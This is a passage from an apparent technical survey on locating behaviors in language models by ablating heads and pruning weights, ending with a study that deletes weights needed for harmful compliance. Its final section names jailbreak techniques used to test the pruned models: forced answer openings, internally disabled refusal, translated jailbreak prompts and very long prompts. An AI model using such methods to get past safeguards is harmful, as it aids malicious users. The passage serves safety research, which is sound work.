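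Some of this repair happens without backup components. A transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the logits. Removing an attention head often shrinks the stream, so the division magnifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure only a rough indication.

Later neurons can also cancel part of what a head writes. Suppose that a head adds 10 points and a later neuron subtracts 70% of the head's output, for a net contribution of 3. Removing the head lowers the total by 3 points, and removing the neuron raises it by 7. Additivity predicts that removing both would raise the total by 4, but it falls by 3, because without the head the neuron has nothing to cancel. Additivity fails even though every step is linear, because one component's effect depends on another's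 output.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such counterweights explain self-repair in general. In four models that judged statements true or false, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the effect, then gradually weakened the signal in those neurons. Of 81 later units that the signal could reach, 68 changed their contribution roughly in proportion, and 52 of these opposed the signal. On this account, self-repair occurs because units that already opposed the signal oppose it less after an ablation, not because a new mechanism switches on. The proportional relationship held only within the range of activations that occur naturally, and removing the signal completely can push a model outside that range.

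Rushing and Nanda report that a few heads have far larger effects than the rest, so they still stand out when repair hides much of what they do. This is some reassurance for researchers who only need to know which heads matter, but it doesn't help when repair is nearly complete. How often that happens depends on the model. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies heads that favor a model's prior knowledge over what an image shows. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing a group of 21 heads changed many answers, but 85.5% of those answers stayed the same whichever single head was removed. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%.

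The choice of score can also hide a dependence. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tests models on completing a text with a number larger than one given earlier. Removing five heads selected by a screen from Pythia 1B cut accuracy by 68.6 points. Removing the heads that the same screen selected in OLMo 1B cut accuracy by only 0.6 points, but the logit margin between right and wrong answers shrank by 1.98.

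### Sparsity depends on the coordinates

Counting the weights a behavior depends on requires choosing coordinates. Let Q be a rotation of the residual stream, so that QᵀQ is the identity. We can replace the stream x with Qx, every matrix W_in that takes input from the stream with W_inQᵀ, and every matrix W_out that adds to it with QW_out. Each layer then receives W_inQᵀQx = W_in x, as before, and the final matrix undoes the rotation, so the model gives the same output for every text even though its weights are different.

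Suppose one row of W_in has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1, among its 4,096 entries. After a random rotation, all 4,096 weights in that row are nonzero, with a typical size of 1/64. Cutting the connection then requires zeroing all 4,096 weights instead of one.

The rotation has to leave the normalization steps unchanged. Llama models use RMSNorm, which divides the stream by a measure of its length, and rotation preserves length. *QuaRot* (2024) points out that any learned rescaling must be merged into the neighboring matrices before the rotation. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out one direction, so an arbitrary rotation no longer works.

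Researchers who compress models use this freedom. *Change-of-Basis Pruning via Rotational Invariance* (2025) proposes rotating a network to concentrate importance on fewer parameters, so that more parameters can be removed. *DenoiseRotator* (2025) works out how rotations change the importance that three common pruning methods assign to each weight. A finding that a behavior depends on 0.001% of the weights therefore applies to the model in its original coordinates. Those coordinates might still be special, since common optimizers adjust each weight separately and can favor some axes over others.

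*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that models of the same architecture, trained from different random starting points, compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. The evidence comes from small models, the largest with about 70 million parameters. If the hypothesis holds for larger models, a list of individual weights from one training run would be useless for another.

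Heads and MLP neurons are better defined. In *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) describe transformations that leave a complete language model's function unchanged. Inside a head, only the product WₒWᵥ matters, so replacing Wᵥ with GWᵥ and Wₒ with WₒG⁻¹ has no effect for any invertible matrix G. The matrices that determine where the head attends can be changed in a similar way, though *GaugeQuant* (2026) shows that a common way of encoding positions restricts which changes are possible. These transformations change the weights within a head without mixing it with other heads. Whole heads can only be reordered within their layer, which doesn't change how many of them matter.

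Rotating a layer's neurons into mixtures of one another generally changes the output, because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own input. Suppose two neurons replace negative inputs with zero. Inputs of 3 and −1 give outputs of 3 and 0. Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives about 2.8 and 1.4, which the function leaves unchanged because both are positive, so rotating back gives 3 and −1 instead of 3 and 0. Wolanowsky and colleagues note that their list of symmetries is incomplete, but the additions they mention rescale components or flip signs without mixing neurons.

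Anchored units make a count such as "five heads" mean the same thing under all of these transformations, but they are not necessarily the units a behavior depends on.

### Many sets of weights, one function

Networks with more parameters than they need can also compute the same function with different sets of weights that are not rotations of each other. For instance, replacing a neuron with two copies, each with half the output weights, leaves the function unchanged but makes it depend on two neurons instead of one. Ablation is still unambiguous in a given model, because its weights are all known. But the location of a behavior may differ between training runs, and retraining an edited model can rebuild the behavior from other weights.

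Recovering weights from a network's outputs is harder, and the clearest theorems concern networks without nonlinear steps. Malgouyres and Landsberg (2017), in *Stable recovery of deep linear networks under sparsity constraints*, study a product of K layers,

X = M₁(h₁)M₂(h₂)⋯M_K(h_K) + e

where X is the observed matrix, e is noise, and hᵢ is a sparse list of parameters that determines layer i. With K = 1 this is ordinary compressed sensing. With more layers, X is no longer linear in the parameters. But multiplying out the layers turns each entry of X into a weighted sum of terms, each the product of one parameter from every layer. X is linear in these products, so a condition like those for ordinary sparse recovery can apply to them.

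Roughly, the condition requires that any two sparse networks with the same outputs also have the same products. Malgouyres and Landsberg prove that the condition is necessary and sufficient for stable recovery. When it holds and the errors are small enough, the error in the recovered products is at most a constant times δ + η, where δ bounds the noise and η is the misfit of the estimate.

Even then, one can recover the parameters only up to rescaling. If two layers have one parameter each and their product is 6, the parameters could be 2 and 3 or 1 and 6. In general, multiplying each layer's parameters by a factor leaves the product of the layers unchanged if the factors multiply to 1. Rescaling doesn't change which parameters are zero, so the theorem still identifies the support if the nonzero parameters are large enough.

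Malgouyres and Landsberg give a simple test for sparse convolutional linear networks, which apply sliding filters. The test combines any two allowed supports and sets all their parameters to 1. If any entry of the resulting matrix exceeds 1, two routes through the network reach the same output, and the data can't separate them. Some wavelet transforms pass, but Malgouyres and Landsberg expect few other networks to. The theorem doesn't cover transformers, and there is little reason to expect a similar guarantee for them, because their layers are nonlinear and connect inputs to outputs by a vast number of overlapping routes.

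### More features than dimensions

A feature is a property that a model represents internally, such as whether a text is in French or concerns viruses. If every feature had a direction perpendicular to all the others, a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions could represent at most 4,096 features. Under superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all perpendicular.

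Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network can measure each feature by multiplying the current vector by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the results. When only f₁ is active, the measurements are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and replacing negative values with zero gives the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. When f₁ and f₂ are both active, the measurement for each is only 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works well if features rarely occur together.

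If someone tries to remove f₁ by zeroing the weights attached to the first coordinate, the measurement of f₁ falls to zero, but those of f₂ and f₃ also fall, from 1 to 0.75. All three features use that coordinate, so deleting weights there cannot affect f₁ alone.

Features interfere with each other less in spaces with more dimensions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64. If 100 other features are active at full strength, their combined interference is typically about 10/64, or 0.16. A model can therefore represent many more features than it has dimensions, as long as few are active at once.

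Sparse recovery can fail when researchers try to explain a behavior using measured features that overlap. The columns for the three features above can have correlations of −0.5, but a simple guarantee that the lasso will find two relevant columns requires correlations smaller than 1/3 in absolute value. Randomized ablation of neurons avoids this problem, but a neuron that it correctly identifies as necessary for the behavior may also contribute to a dozen others.

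In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) steered a model's text toward 150 concepts by adjusting 256 units for each concept. The sets of units overlapped extensively, with 81 units appearing in more than 80% of them. This overlap need not be superposition, because the shared units might perform some general step in writing. Ernst and colleagues also cite a 2026 result by Arora and colleagues that some circuits are about as sparse in MLP neurons as in the features that interpretability tools extract. Superposition may therefore obstruct localization more for some behaviors than for others.

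### Too many weights to test

At one minute per test, a single machine would take about 640 days to run the roughly 920,000 tests for 80,000 relevant weights, before multiplying by the constant factor.

The ablation rate is also a problem, because if each test removes a random 0.001% of the weights, each weight is removed in only about nine of the 920,000 tests. Removing half of the weights at a time would give far more data on each weight but would probably destroy the model.

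Researchers score individual weights with gradients, usually by combining each weight's value with how quickly a measure of the behavior changes as that weight changes. The guarantees for random ablation don't apply to these scores, because a gradient measures the effect of tiny changes to the intact model, not the effect of removing groups of weights.

A gradient score can miss both of the redundant heads. Let a and b be their strengths, from 0 to 1, and let the behavior score be 40(1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)). When both heads are at full strength, the behavior score is 40 and its slope with respect to each strength is zero. The gradient score would therefore rank both heads as irrelevant, although removing both lowers the behavior score to zero.

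### Errors from deleting many weights at once

Let L be the behavior score, wᵢ the weights to delete and gᵢ their gradients. A first-order estimate says that setting these weights to zero changes the score by −Σgᵢwᵢ. The next term in the expansion is

½ΣᵢΣⱼHᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ

where Hᵢⱼ measures how the gradient for weight i changes as weight j changes. The first-order estimate omits this term and all the higher ones. They are negligible for sufficiently small changes, but deleting a weight changes it by its entire value.

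The number of interactions grows much faster than the number of weights. A set of 80,000 weights contains about 3.2 billion pairs. Suppose each weight has a first-order effect of 0.001 points, for a total of 80. An average interaction of 0.000000025 points per pair would also total 80 points, which would either double the predicted effect or cancel it, depending on its sign. The error could be much smaller if positive and negative interactions offset each other.

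Saturation can produce large errors even without redundancy. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability 99.3%, which corresponds to a logit of 5 in a yes-or-no choice, and deleting a set of weights lowers the logit by 10. Extrapolating from the slope at the starting point gives a fall of about 7 percentage points, but the probability actually falls by nearly 99 points, to 0.7%. Scoring weights by their effect on the logit would avoid this particular error.

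Ernst and colleagues observed such failures when they added to activations rather than deleting weights. They had Llama 3.2 3B translate English words into French, and tested units from the 16 that a first-order estimate ranked highest. Some of these units lowered the correct answer's logit, and the best strength for one unit could depend on another.

On six tasks whose answers don't appear in the prompt, repeatedly re-estimating which 64 units to adjust, and by how much, gave higher average accuracy than selecting the units once. Accuracy rose from 66% to 89% in Llama 3.2 3B and from 53% to 87% in Qwen 3 8B. Better selection accounts for only part of the gain, because the repeated procedure also chose a separate strength for each unit, while one-time selection used a common scale.

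### Checking the assumptions in a given model

These problems may not be severe in every model. Researchers can test both the list of components and the assumption that effects add up by predicting the results of new ablations. These should include removing all the selected components together, since random tests at low ablation rates rarely do this. Researchers should also repeat the search at several ablation rates. If effects add up, the estimates will stay about the same, but if two components back each other up, their estimates will rise in proportion to the rate.

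*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a search for backups like the one Elhelo and colleagues propose. The study removed the circuit that represents whether something is alive from each of four models, then searched again and found almost no working replacement. This is evidence against a compact backup that the same search could detect, but a backup might be spread over many connections or appear only with different prompts.

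A search for individual weights can be repeated after a random rotation that preserves the model's function. This would show how much the result depends on the original coordinates. If the number of weights needed to remove the behavior rises from thousands to millions, the sparsity depends on those coordinates, though deleting the original weights may still be useful in that model. Repeating the search in separately trained models would show whether the location is stable across training runs.

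Testing neighboring abilities, such as ordinary cell biology after a virology deletion, can show whether the selected weights also serve other behaviors.

The first-order estimate is the easiest to check. The researcher can delete 100 of the selected weights, then 1,000, then 10,000, and compare the measured change with the prediction each time. If the two diverge early, she can delete the weights in smaller batches and recompute the gradients after each batch.

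## Finding a handful of attention heads by random ablation

Models have few enough attention heads for random ablation to be practical. Bair and colleagues tried it on six Llama and Qwen chat models with 512 to 1,920 heads each. They looked for the heads responsible for four abilities: solving school math word problems (from GSM8K), writing short programs (from the MBPP benchmark), swearing and rhyming. To measure swearing, they wrote 12 prompts that ask for profanity, such as a request for words to filter from a website, and counted the swear words in the answers.

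### The procedure

1. Take a sample of the task, such as 100 GSM8K questions.
2. Draw up 100 to 400 masks. Each mask is a list of heads to switch off, usually 1 to 5% of the total.
3. Apply one mask at a time and record the model's accuracy on the sample.
4. Use the lasso to predict accuracy from which heads were off.
5. Select the five heads with the most negative coefficients, meaning those whose removal appears to lower accuracy the most.
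6. Switch off all five together and test the model on the full benchmark and on unrelated ones.

Random masking includes each head in each mask with a fixed probability, so some heads end up in more masks than others. Balanced masking puts every head in about the same number of masks, and it usually did better.

Bair and colleagues compared both versions against greedy search on Llama 3.1 8B. Full greedy search ablates each of the 1,024 heads alone, removes the one that matters most, and repeats this until it has removed five, which takes 5,120 evaluations. One-shot greedy search tests each head once and removes the top five. The table shows how much the score fell after removing the five heads each method found, with the number of evaluations in brackets.

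| Task | Full greedy | One-shot greedy | Random masks | Balanced masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 55.4 (5,120) | 47.9 (1,024) | 39.5 (200) | 48.4 (100) |
| Code | 20.0 (5,120) | 17.0 (1,024) | 9.4 (200) | 16.0 (200) |
| Swearing | 87.5 (5,120) | 59.9 (1,024) | 85.4 (400) | 85.4 (200) |
| Rhyming | 59.3 (5,120) | 43.4 (1,024) | 28.3 (100) | 34.5 (100) |

The mask counts don't include the evaluations needed for tuning. Bair and colleagues chose the number of masks and the ablation rate for each model and task, keeping the settings whose heads did the most damage when ablated. They recommend starting with 100, 200 and 300 masks at each of three rates. Running all nine combinations separately takes 1,800 evaluations, more than one-shot greedy search needs on this model. The method therefore needs fewer evaluations than greedy search only if one already knows roughly which settings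 work, or if the model has many more heads.

Bair and colleagues also chose the number five themselves, rather than getting it from the regression, to leave room for mistakes in the ranking. They kept the lasso's penalty weak because a stronger one could set every coefficient to zero.

### What happens without the five heads

The next table gives the change in each target score, averaged over three runs with balanced masks. The numbers in brackets are the average change on four general benchmarks, which cover common-sense completion, reading comprehension, science questions and exam questions in many subjects.

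| Model | Word problems | Code | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −40.6 (−1.0) | −11.7 (−0.7) | −80.0 (−0.5) | −18.3 (−2.7) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −40.8 (−1.3) | −10.4 (−1.0) | −36.0 (−1.2) | −20.1 (−0.7) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −22.8 (−1.0) | −6.9 (−1.2) | −73.0 (−1.5) | −32.7 (−0.5) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | −23.3 (−0.2) | −36.0 (−2.2) | −32.6 (−1.4) | −30.1 (−2.6) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −60.5 (−1.0) | −34.9 (−3.7) | −61.2 (−0.3) | −27.7 (−3.6) |
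| Qwen 2.5 3B | −31.7 (−0.7) | −49.0 (−1.8) | −21.8 (−0.1) | −17.4 (−0.6) |

The most useful control was removing five random heads from Llama 3.1 8B, which lowered the GSM8K math score by 6.0 points (standard deviation 5.8) and general benchmark scores by an average of 1.1 points. Removing the selected math heads lowered the GSM8K score by 40.6 points, about seven times as much, and general benchmark scores by an average of 1.0 points, about the same as removing random heads.

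Two further checks support the math result in this model. Replacing each head's output with its average instead of zero lowered GSM8K accuracy by 36.3 points. This check was needed because zeroing a head can push later layers into states that never occur in normal use. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) summarizes this problem as "ablation is not removal". Ablating the heads found with GSM8K also lowered accuracy on plain sums by 60.2 points, so they aren't specific to the wording of one benchmark. In Llama 3.2 1B, however, ablating the GSM8K heads lowered accuracy on plain sums only from 51.7% to 49.7%.

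A small drop in the general average can hide a larger loss on one task. Removing the coding heads from Qwen 2.5 7B lowered its score on common-sense completion from 80.4% to 71.3%, but its score on exam questions hardly changed, so the average fell by only 3.7 points.

Tasks similar to the target task give a stricter test of whether the heads are specific to it. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, used a similar ablation screen to find five heads for each of six tasks (arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates, clock times and facts) in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task, removing the selected heads damaged their own task clearly more than the other five tasks. But a check on a larger set of prompts showed that the arithmetic heads of Qwen 2.5 7B were not specific to arithmetic.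 Removing them lowered scores by 9.2 points on arithmetic and by up to 10.0 points on the tasks used for comparison, mostly on clock times.

The swearing result is the most dramatic and the hardest to interpret. In Llama 3.1 8B, nearly all of the effect comes from head 2 in layer 11 (L11H2, counting from zero). Removing this head alone lowered the swearing score by 82 points. The score counts swear words, so a model that politely declined would get the same result as one that could no longer produce the words. The ablation might therefore have removed the disposition to swear and left the capability intact. The results also varied widely in some models. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the score fell by an average of 32.6 points, with a standard deviation of 30.2.

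Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models localize abilities more strongly, but some of their results show the opposite. Ablation reduced swearing more in the 1B Llama model than in the 3B one, and it reduced performance on word problems less in the 14B Qwen model than in either smaller one.

### Why the search misses most of the heads

The method is better at damaging an ability than at finding the right heads. Bair and colleagues treated the ranking from one-shot greedy search on GSM8K as the ground truth and measured recall, the share of its top heads that also ranked at the top when using the balanced masks.

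| Evaluations | Recall of top 2 | Recall of top 5 | Recall of top 10 | Fall on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 40.6 |
| 200 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 44.1 |
| 300 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 52.4 |

The earlier estimate for five heads was about 27 tests before constant factors, so one might have expected better recall from 300 tests. Recall is low partly because the reference list is unreliable. The two greedy searches agree on only three of their five math heads, so scoring one against the other would give a recall of 0.6.

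The rule also assumes dense tests, such as switching off half the heads each time. At an ablation rate of 2%, a mask misses all five relevant heads about 90% of the time. *Information-theoretic limits on sparse signal recovery* (Wang, Wainwright and Ramchandran, 2008) shows that the number of tests any method needs rises sharply as the average number of relevant components per test falls toward zero. Here that average, the ablation rate times k, is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1. *The Price of Sparsity* (Chaabouni and Gamarnik, 2025) shows that sparse tests increase the number needed by only a logarithmic factor if each test still touches many relevant components, but these masks touch far too few.

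A counting argument gives a rough estimate of how much the ablation rate matters. Identifying one of the 9 trillion sets of five heads takes 43 bits. Suppose that five heads have equal effects, the others have none, and the readings are perfect. Each test then shows how many of the five heads were off. If each test turns off a random half of all heads, it provides about 2.2 bits, so finding the five takes at least 20 tests. At a rate of 2%, each test provides about 0.48 bits, so it takes at least 90. Bair and colleagues used 100 tests at the 2% rate for GSM8K, with noisy readings and unequal effects.

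With those settings, each head is off in only two of the 100 tests, and there are 4,950 ways to choose those two. If the assignment is random, about 100 pairs of heads will be off in exactly the same two tests, and no analysis of the readings can tell the two heads in such a pair apart. The design therefore fails the uniqueness condition even when only one head is relevant.

Each mask switches off about 20 heads, so a reading for one head also depends on the other 19 and on the choice of questions. If this adds noise of 5 points per test, the average of two readings is typically off by about 3.5 points. Among 1,024 heads, the largest error will be around 10 points. A head with a 28-point effect will stand out, but heads with effects of 5 or 8 points will be hard to distinguish from heads that do nothing.

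This is also why the final ablation works so well. Removing L15H13 alone from Llama 3.1 8B lowers the GSM8K score by 28 points, and removing L16H21 as well brings the total drop to 35. Any five-head list that contains these two will cause most of the possible damage, and wrong guesses for the other three matter little because removing most heads does almost no harm. The five-head ablation is therefore good evidence that math depends heavily on one or two heads, but weak evidence about the other three.

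Quirke saw a similar pattern with orthogonal matching pursuit, a different recovery algorithm that builds its explanation one component at a time. Using 256 masks of 32 heads each, and then 1,024 masks of eight, the algorithm found the dominant arithmetic head in Qwen and the top head for digits in Llama, but not all of the five-head sets.

### Modeling interactions between heads

Sparse masks also make backup heads very hard to detect. At a rate of 2%, two particular heads are off together in one test out of 2,500, so 100 tests will probably never remove both. Full greedy search has a better chance of finding backups because it tests all the remaining heads again after removing one, though it can't find a pair of heads that each seem useless at the start. This retesting may be one reason it did more damage than one-shot search on all four tasks.

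The effects of removing individual heads don't simply add up. One-shot greedy search ranked heads by how much swearing fell when each was turned off alone, then selected L11H2 and four others. Removing all five lowered the swearing score by 60 points, while removing only L11H2 lowered it by 82. Also removing the other four apparently brought some of the swearing back, although part of the difference may be chance because there were only 12 prompts.

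Shah and colleagues tested the additivity assumption on a larger scale. They fitted a linear model to the results of random ablations of 5 to 10% of a network's components, then used it to predict the results of ablations not used in the fit. The predictions correlated well with the results in image classifiers with 2,306 to 82,944 components. But this took 50,000 to 200,000 ablations per classifier, or at least two for every component, whereas 100 masks for 1,024 heads is about one for every ten heads.

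*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) also estimates interactions between heads. It switches off random subsets of about half the heads, then fits a series of small decision trees to the results. A tree can branch on whether one head is on and then on whether another is, so it can represent an effect that depends on the combination of the two. The method converts the trees into a sum of terms, each for a single head or a group of heads, and keeps the largest terms.

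The earlier example of two redundant heads shows what this adds. The score is 40 if at least one head is on and 0 if both are off. Let a be 1 when the first head is on and −1 when it is off, and define b in the same way for the second. Then

score = 30 + 10a + 10b − 10ab

The interaction term ab is as large as either head's own term. A lasso with only a and b as inputs explains two thirds of the variation across the four cases. It predicts a score of 50 when both heads are on and 10 when both are off.

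Butler and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B on US history questions, searching three layers (96 heads) at a time with 5,000 random subsets. They wanted to remove many heads while keeping accuracy high, which is the reverse of a knockout. At every level of pruning they tried, keeping the heads they selected with ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy on new questions than keeping those they selected with the lasso. Interactions between heads, particularly heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variation in the deeper layers.

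Bair and colleagues then compared how well the two methods find math heads. ProxySPEX, with 500 evaluations, found five heads whose removal lowered GSM8K by 41.9 points, while balanced masks with 300 evaluations achieved a drop of 41.1. ProxySPEX had a tenth of its original budget, but it had the advantage of searching only layers 14 to 16, which contain both dominant math heads, while the lasso searched the whole model. The small difference in damage means little, because balanced masks with 300 evaluations averaged a drop of 52.4 points in the other set of runs.

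The results are compatible because the tasks differ. A linear model will find a single head with an effect of 28 points. Choosing dozens of heads to remove at once is harder, because the list may include both a head and its backup.

### Heads that affect many tasks

Some heads matter for much more than one ability. Bair and colleagues call them universal heads and found between one and four in each of five models, all in the first two layers. Removing L1H29 from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its GSM8K score from 78.5% to 1.2% and its scores on both coding benchmarks to zero. On math problems, the model repeated one sentence of its reasoning, and it answered every MBPP task with the same prime-checking function.

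"Universal" is a slight exaggeration, since removing L1H29 left the swearing and rhyming scores almost unchanged. Removing L1H31, in the same layer, lowered the math score by a similar amount but the exam-question score by only 0.2 points. Bair and colleagues haven't established what these heads do. L0H31 attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text, and they suggest that it helps later heads use that position as a default place to direct attention.

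Removing these heads also damages other abilities, so they are useless for removing one ability selectively. The search sometimes returned them, and Bair and colleagues filtered them out of the task lists. The low general damage in their main results therefore depends partly on this filtering, and anyone who removed the lasso's top five heads without checking them could break the model.

### Hazardous knowledge and answer formats

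The method worked much less well on WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Removing the top five heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered the biology score from 72.5% to 72.0%, chemistry from 53.2% to 50.0% and cybersecurity from 45.9% to 43.3%. Greedy search didn't produce large falls either, so a shortage of tests can't be the whole explanation. The knowledge may not depend on a few heads, or other components may take over when a few are removed. Facts about pathogens could also be stored mainly in the MLP neurons, which this search doesn't ablate.

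In the smaller Llama models, removing one head was enough to reduce all three WMDP scores to about chance.

| | Llama 3.2 3B, intact | Without L0H14 | Llama 3.2 1B, intact | Without L0H22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 64.5 | 23.4 | 56.5 | 26.0 |
| WMDP chemistry | 45.1 | 24.8 | 43.6 | 26.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 40.7 | 25.6 | 36.4 | 22.4 |
| General exam questions (MMLU) | 60.4 | 23.7 | 45.9 | 24.6 |
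| Word problems (GSM8K) | 65.7 | 64.4 | 32.9 | 34.0 |

The 3B model's scores fell to chance on both WMDP and MMLU, which covers mostly harmless subjects in the same format. Bair and colleagues infer that these heads are used to answer a type of multiple-choice question, not questions on a particular subject. The WMDP score alone might have suggested that the model had lost its hazardous knowledge.

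The affected type of task appears to be quite narrow. ARC Challenge also has multiple-choice science questions, yet its scores stayed within half a point of the original, possibly because the usual versions of MMLU and WMDP score the letter of the answer, while the usual version of ARC scores its full text. Ablating a head that helps the model connect an answer with its letter would produce this pattern. If so, the ablated model might still be able to explain in ordinary sentences the answers it can no longer select from a list.

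### Necessary, but not sufficient

Bair and colleagues describe the task-specific heads they found as necessary but not sufficient. When they kept these heads and switched off most of the others, the model performed poorly.

Bair and colleagues cite Nikankin and colleagues (2024), who found that, of the two main math heads, L16H21 tends to attend to the first number in a sum and L15H13 to the second. If these heads pass the numbers to other components that add them, removing the heads would ruin the answer even though the components that do the addition were intact.

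Quirke tested whether such heads carry a computation that can be transferred to another prompt. In Qwen 2.5 7B, removing L0H0 damaged the model's ability to add and subtract clock times, and restoring the head's original output while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then copied the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.21. But copying the output from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the prompt receiving it raised the corresponding score by 1.34, so the head seems to carry general information about its prompt rather than an instruction to add. None of the heads tested this way transferred a computation cleanly, though the method might have missed some that do.

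The experiments on math and swearing are therefore evidence that these abilities depend on a few attention heads, but they provide little evidence of where the models store them. Bair and colleagues did not test relearning, so it is unknown how quickly Llama 3.1 8B would recover its arithmetic if it were retrained with L15H13 and L16H21 still switched off.

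## Deleting the weights that produce harmful answers

A search over whole attention heads can locate a behavior only roughly. Orgad and colleagues instead searched for individual weights that a chat model needs to comply with harmful requests, such as requests for malware, but hardly needs for anything else. They worked with the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B, and retrained the edited models to see whether the harmful answers came back. They also applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad advice makes a model misbehave in general.

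### How the method scores a weight

Take a harmful request and a harmful answer to it. Let L be the model's loss on that answer, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. The score of a weight w is

s = w × ∂L/∂w

Setting w to zero changes it by −w, so the loss changes by approximately −s. A negative score therefore means that deleting the weight makes the harmful answer less likely. If w is 0.02 and the gradient is −0.5, the score is −0.01. Deleting this weight raises the loss by about 0.01, which multiplies the probability of the answer by about 0.99. Like any first-order estimate, the score does not account for interactions between weights.

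The score is an average over 412 harmful requests. The answers came from the same model with its refusals disabled, because a model that refuses produces no harmful answers to score.

Many weights with strongly negative scores help the model write any fluent answer, harmful or not. Orgad and colleagues therefore computed a second score on 412 ordinary instructions, using the absolute value |w × ∂L/∂w|. The aim here is to protect every weight with a strong influence on ordinary answers, whichever direction the influence takes. The method then has three steps:

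1. List as candidates the fraction q of weights with the most negative scores on harmful answers.
2. Protect the fraction p of weights with the largest absolute scores on ordinary answers.
3. Set every unprotected candidate to zero.

Here are four invented weights, with a cutoff of −0.005 for candidates and 0.01 for protection.

| Weight | Gradient on harmful answers | Harmful score | Ordinary score | Outcome |
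|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.5 | −0.010 | 0.0001 | Deleted |
| 0.04 | −0.6 | −0.024 | 0.0200 | Kept, because ordinary answers need it |
| −0.03 | −0.3 | +0.009 | 0.0002 | Kept, because the score is positive |
| 0.50 | −0.002 | −0.001 | 0.0003 | Kept, because the effect is too small |

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of subtracting one set from the other, using absolute scores for both. An absolute score can't distinguish a weight that helps produce harmful answers from one that suppresses them, so Orgad and colleagues kept the sign of the scores for the candidates.

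They chose p and q by trying many combinations on 100 further harmful requests. StrongREJECT, an automated classifier, scored each answer from 0 (a refusal or harmless reply) to 1 (a fully compliant answer with useful detail). They took the combination with the highest accuracy on trivia questions among those that brought the average score below 0.1. If no combination got that low, they took the one with the lowest average among those that kept at least 95% of the original model's utility.

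For Llama, Orgad and colleagues chose a q of 0.004% and a p of 0.07%, which gave about 320,000 candidates and 5.6 million protected weights. The Qwen models needed smaller candidate sets, with q at 0.001% for the 14B model and 0.0007% for the 32B model. After removing the protected weights from the candidates, they deleted between 0.0005% and 0.001% of each model's weights. In Llama that is at most about 80,000 weights, so at least three quarters of the candidates were protected, compared with 0.07% of all weights. Most of the weights that matter most for harmful answers in Llama therefore also matter for ordinary ones, and the deleted weights came from the minority that don't.

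### Harmfulness before and after

These models already refuse most harmful requests, so a useful test has to get past the refusals. Orgad and colleagues used several kinds of attack, including forcing the opening words of the answer, disabling refusal inside the model, and using very long prompts or prompts in other languages. The table gives average StrongREJECT scores before and after pruning.

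| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced opening | 0.58 → 0.05 | 0.17 → 0.01 | 0.21 → 0.01 |
| Forced opening, refusal disabled | 0.79 → 0.14 | 0.64 → 0.03 | 0.66 → 0.06 |
| Translated requests with a jailbreak prompt | 0.24 → 0.00 | 0.15 → 0.00 | 0.34 → 0.00 |
| Very long prompts | 0.43 → 0.24 | 0.29 → 0.02 | 0.24 → 0.01 |

The first two rows show the best results with a loss of at most 0.05 in trivia accuracy. With Orgad and colleagues' final settings, trivia accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.64 in Llama and from 0.69 to 0.65 in the 14B Qwen model. Average accuracy on six tests of reasoning and reading fell from 0.63 to 0.58 in Llama and from 0.66 to 0.62 in Qwen. These losses are modest but not negligible for a change to one weight in 100,000.

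The requests behind the first two rows come from the same collection as those used to select the weights. On a separate collection, with the opening forced and refusal disabled, pruning lowered the Llama model's harmfulness score from 0.67 to 0.35, a reduction of about half, compared with 82% in the table. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. Some of the difference between collections may come from the choice of settings, but the method works less well on unfamiliar requests.

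Llama also remained vulnerable to long prompts. At a moderate length, the pruned model scored 0.25 and the original 0.22, so pruning gave no protection. The Qwen models did not have this weakness.

A pruned model can get a low harmfulness score because its answers are garbled. Under the strongest attack, some of the pruned models' answers were loops of cautionary phrases or a single repeated letter, which StrongREJECT rates as harmless. When only the opening of the answer was forced, the coherence of the 14B Qwen model's answers to harmful requests fell from 0.96 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its answers to trivia questions stayed coherent. In Llama, coherence on harmful requests fell only from 0.72 to 0.69. Garbled text is no use to a malicious user, but it suggests that pruning damaged the model's general handling of these requests as well as its knowledge of what to write.

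### Random weights, next-ranked weights and facts

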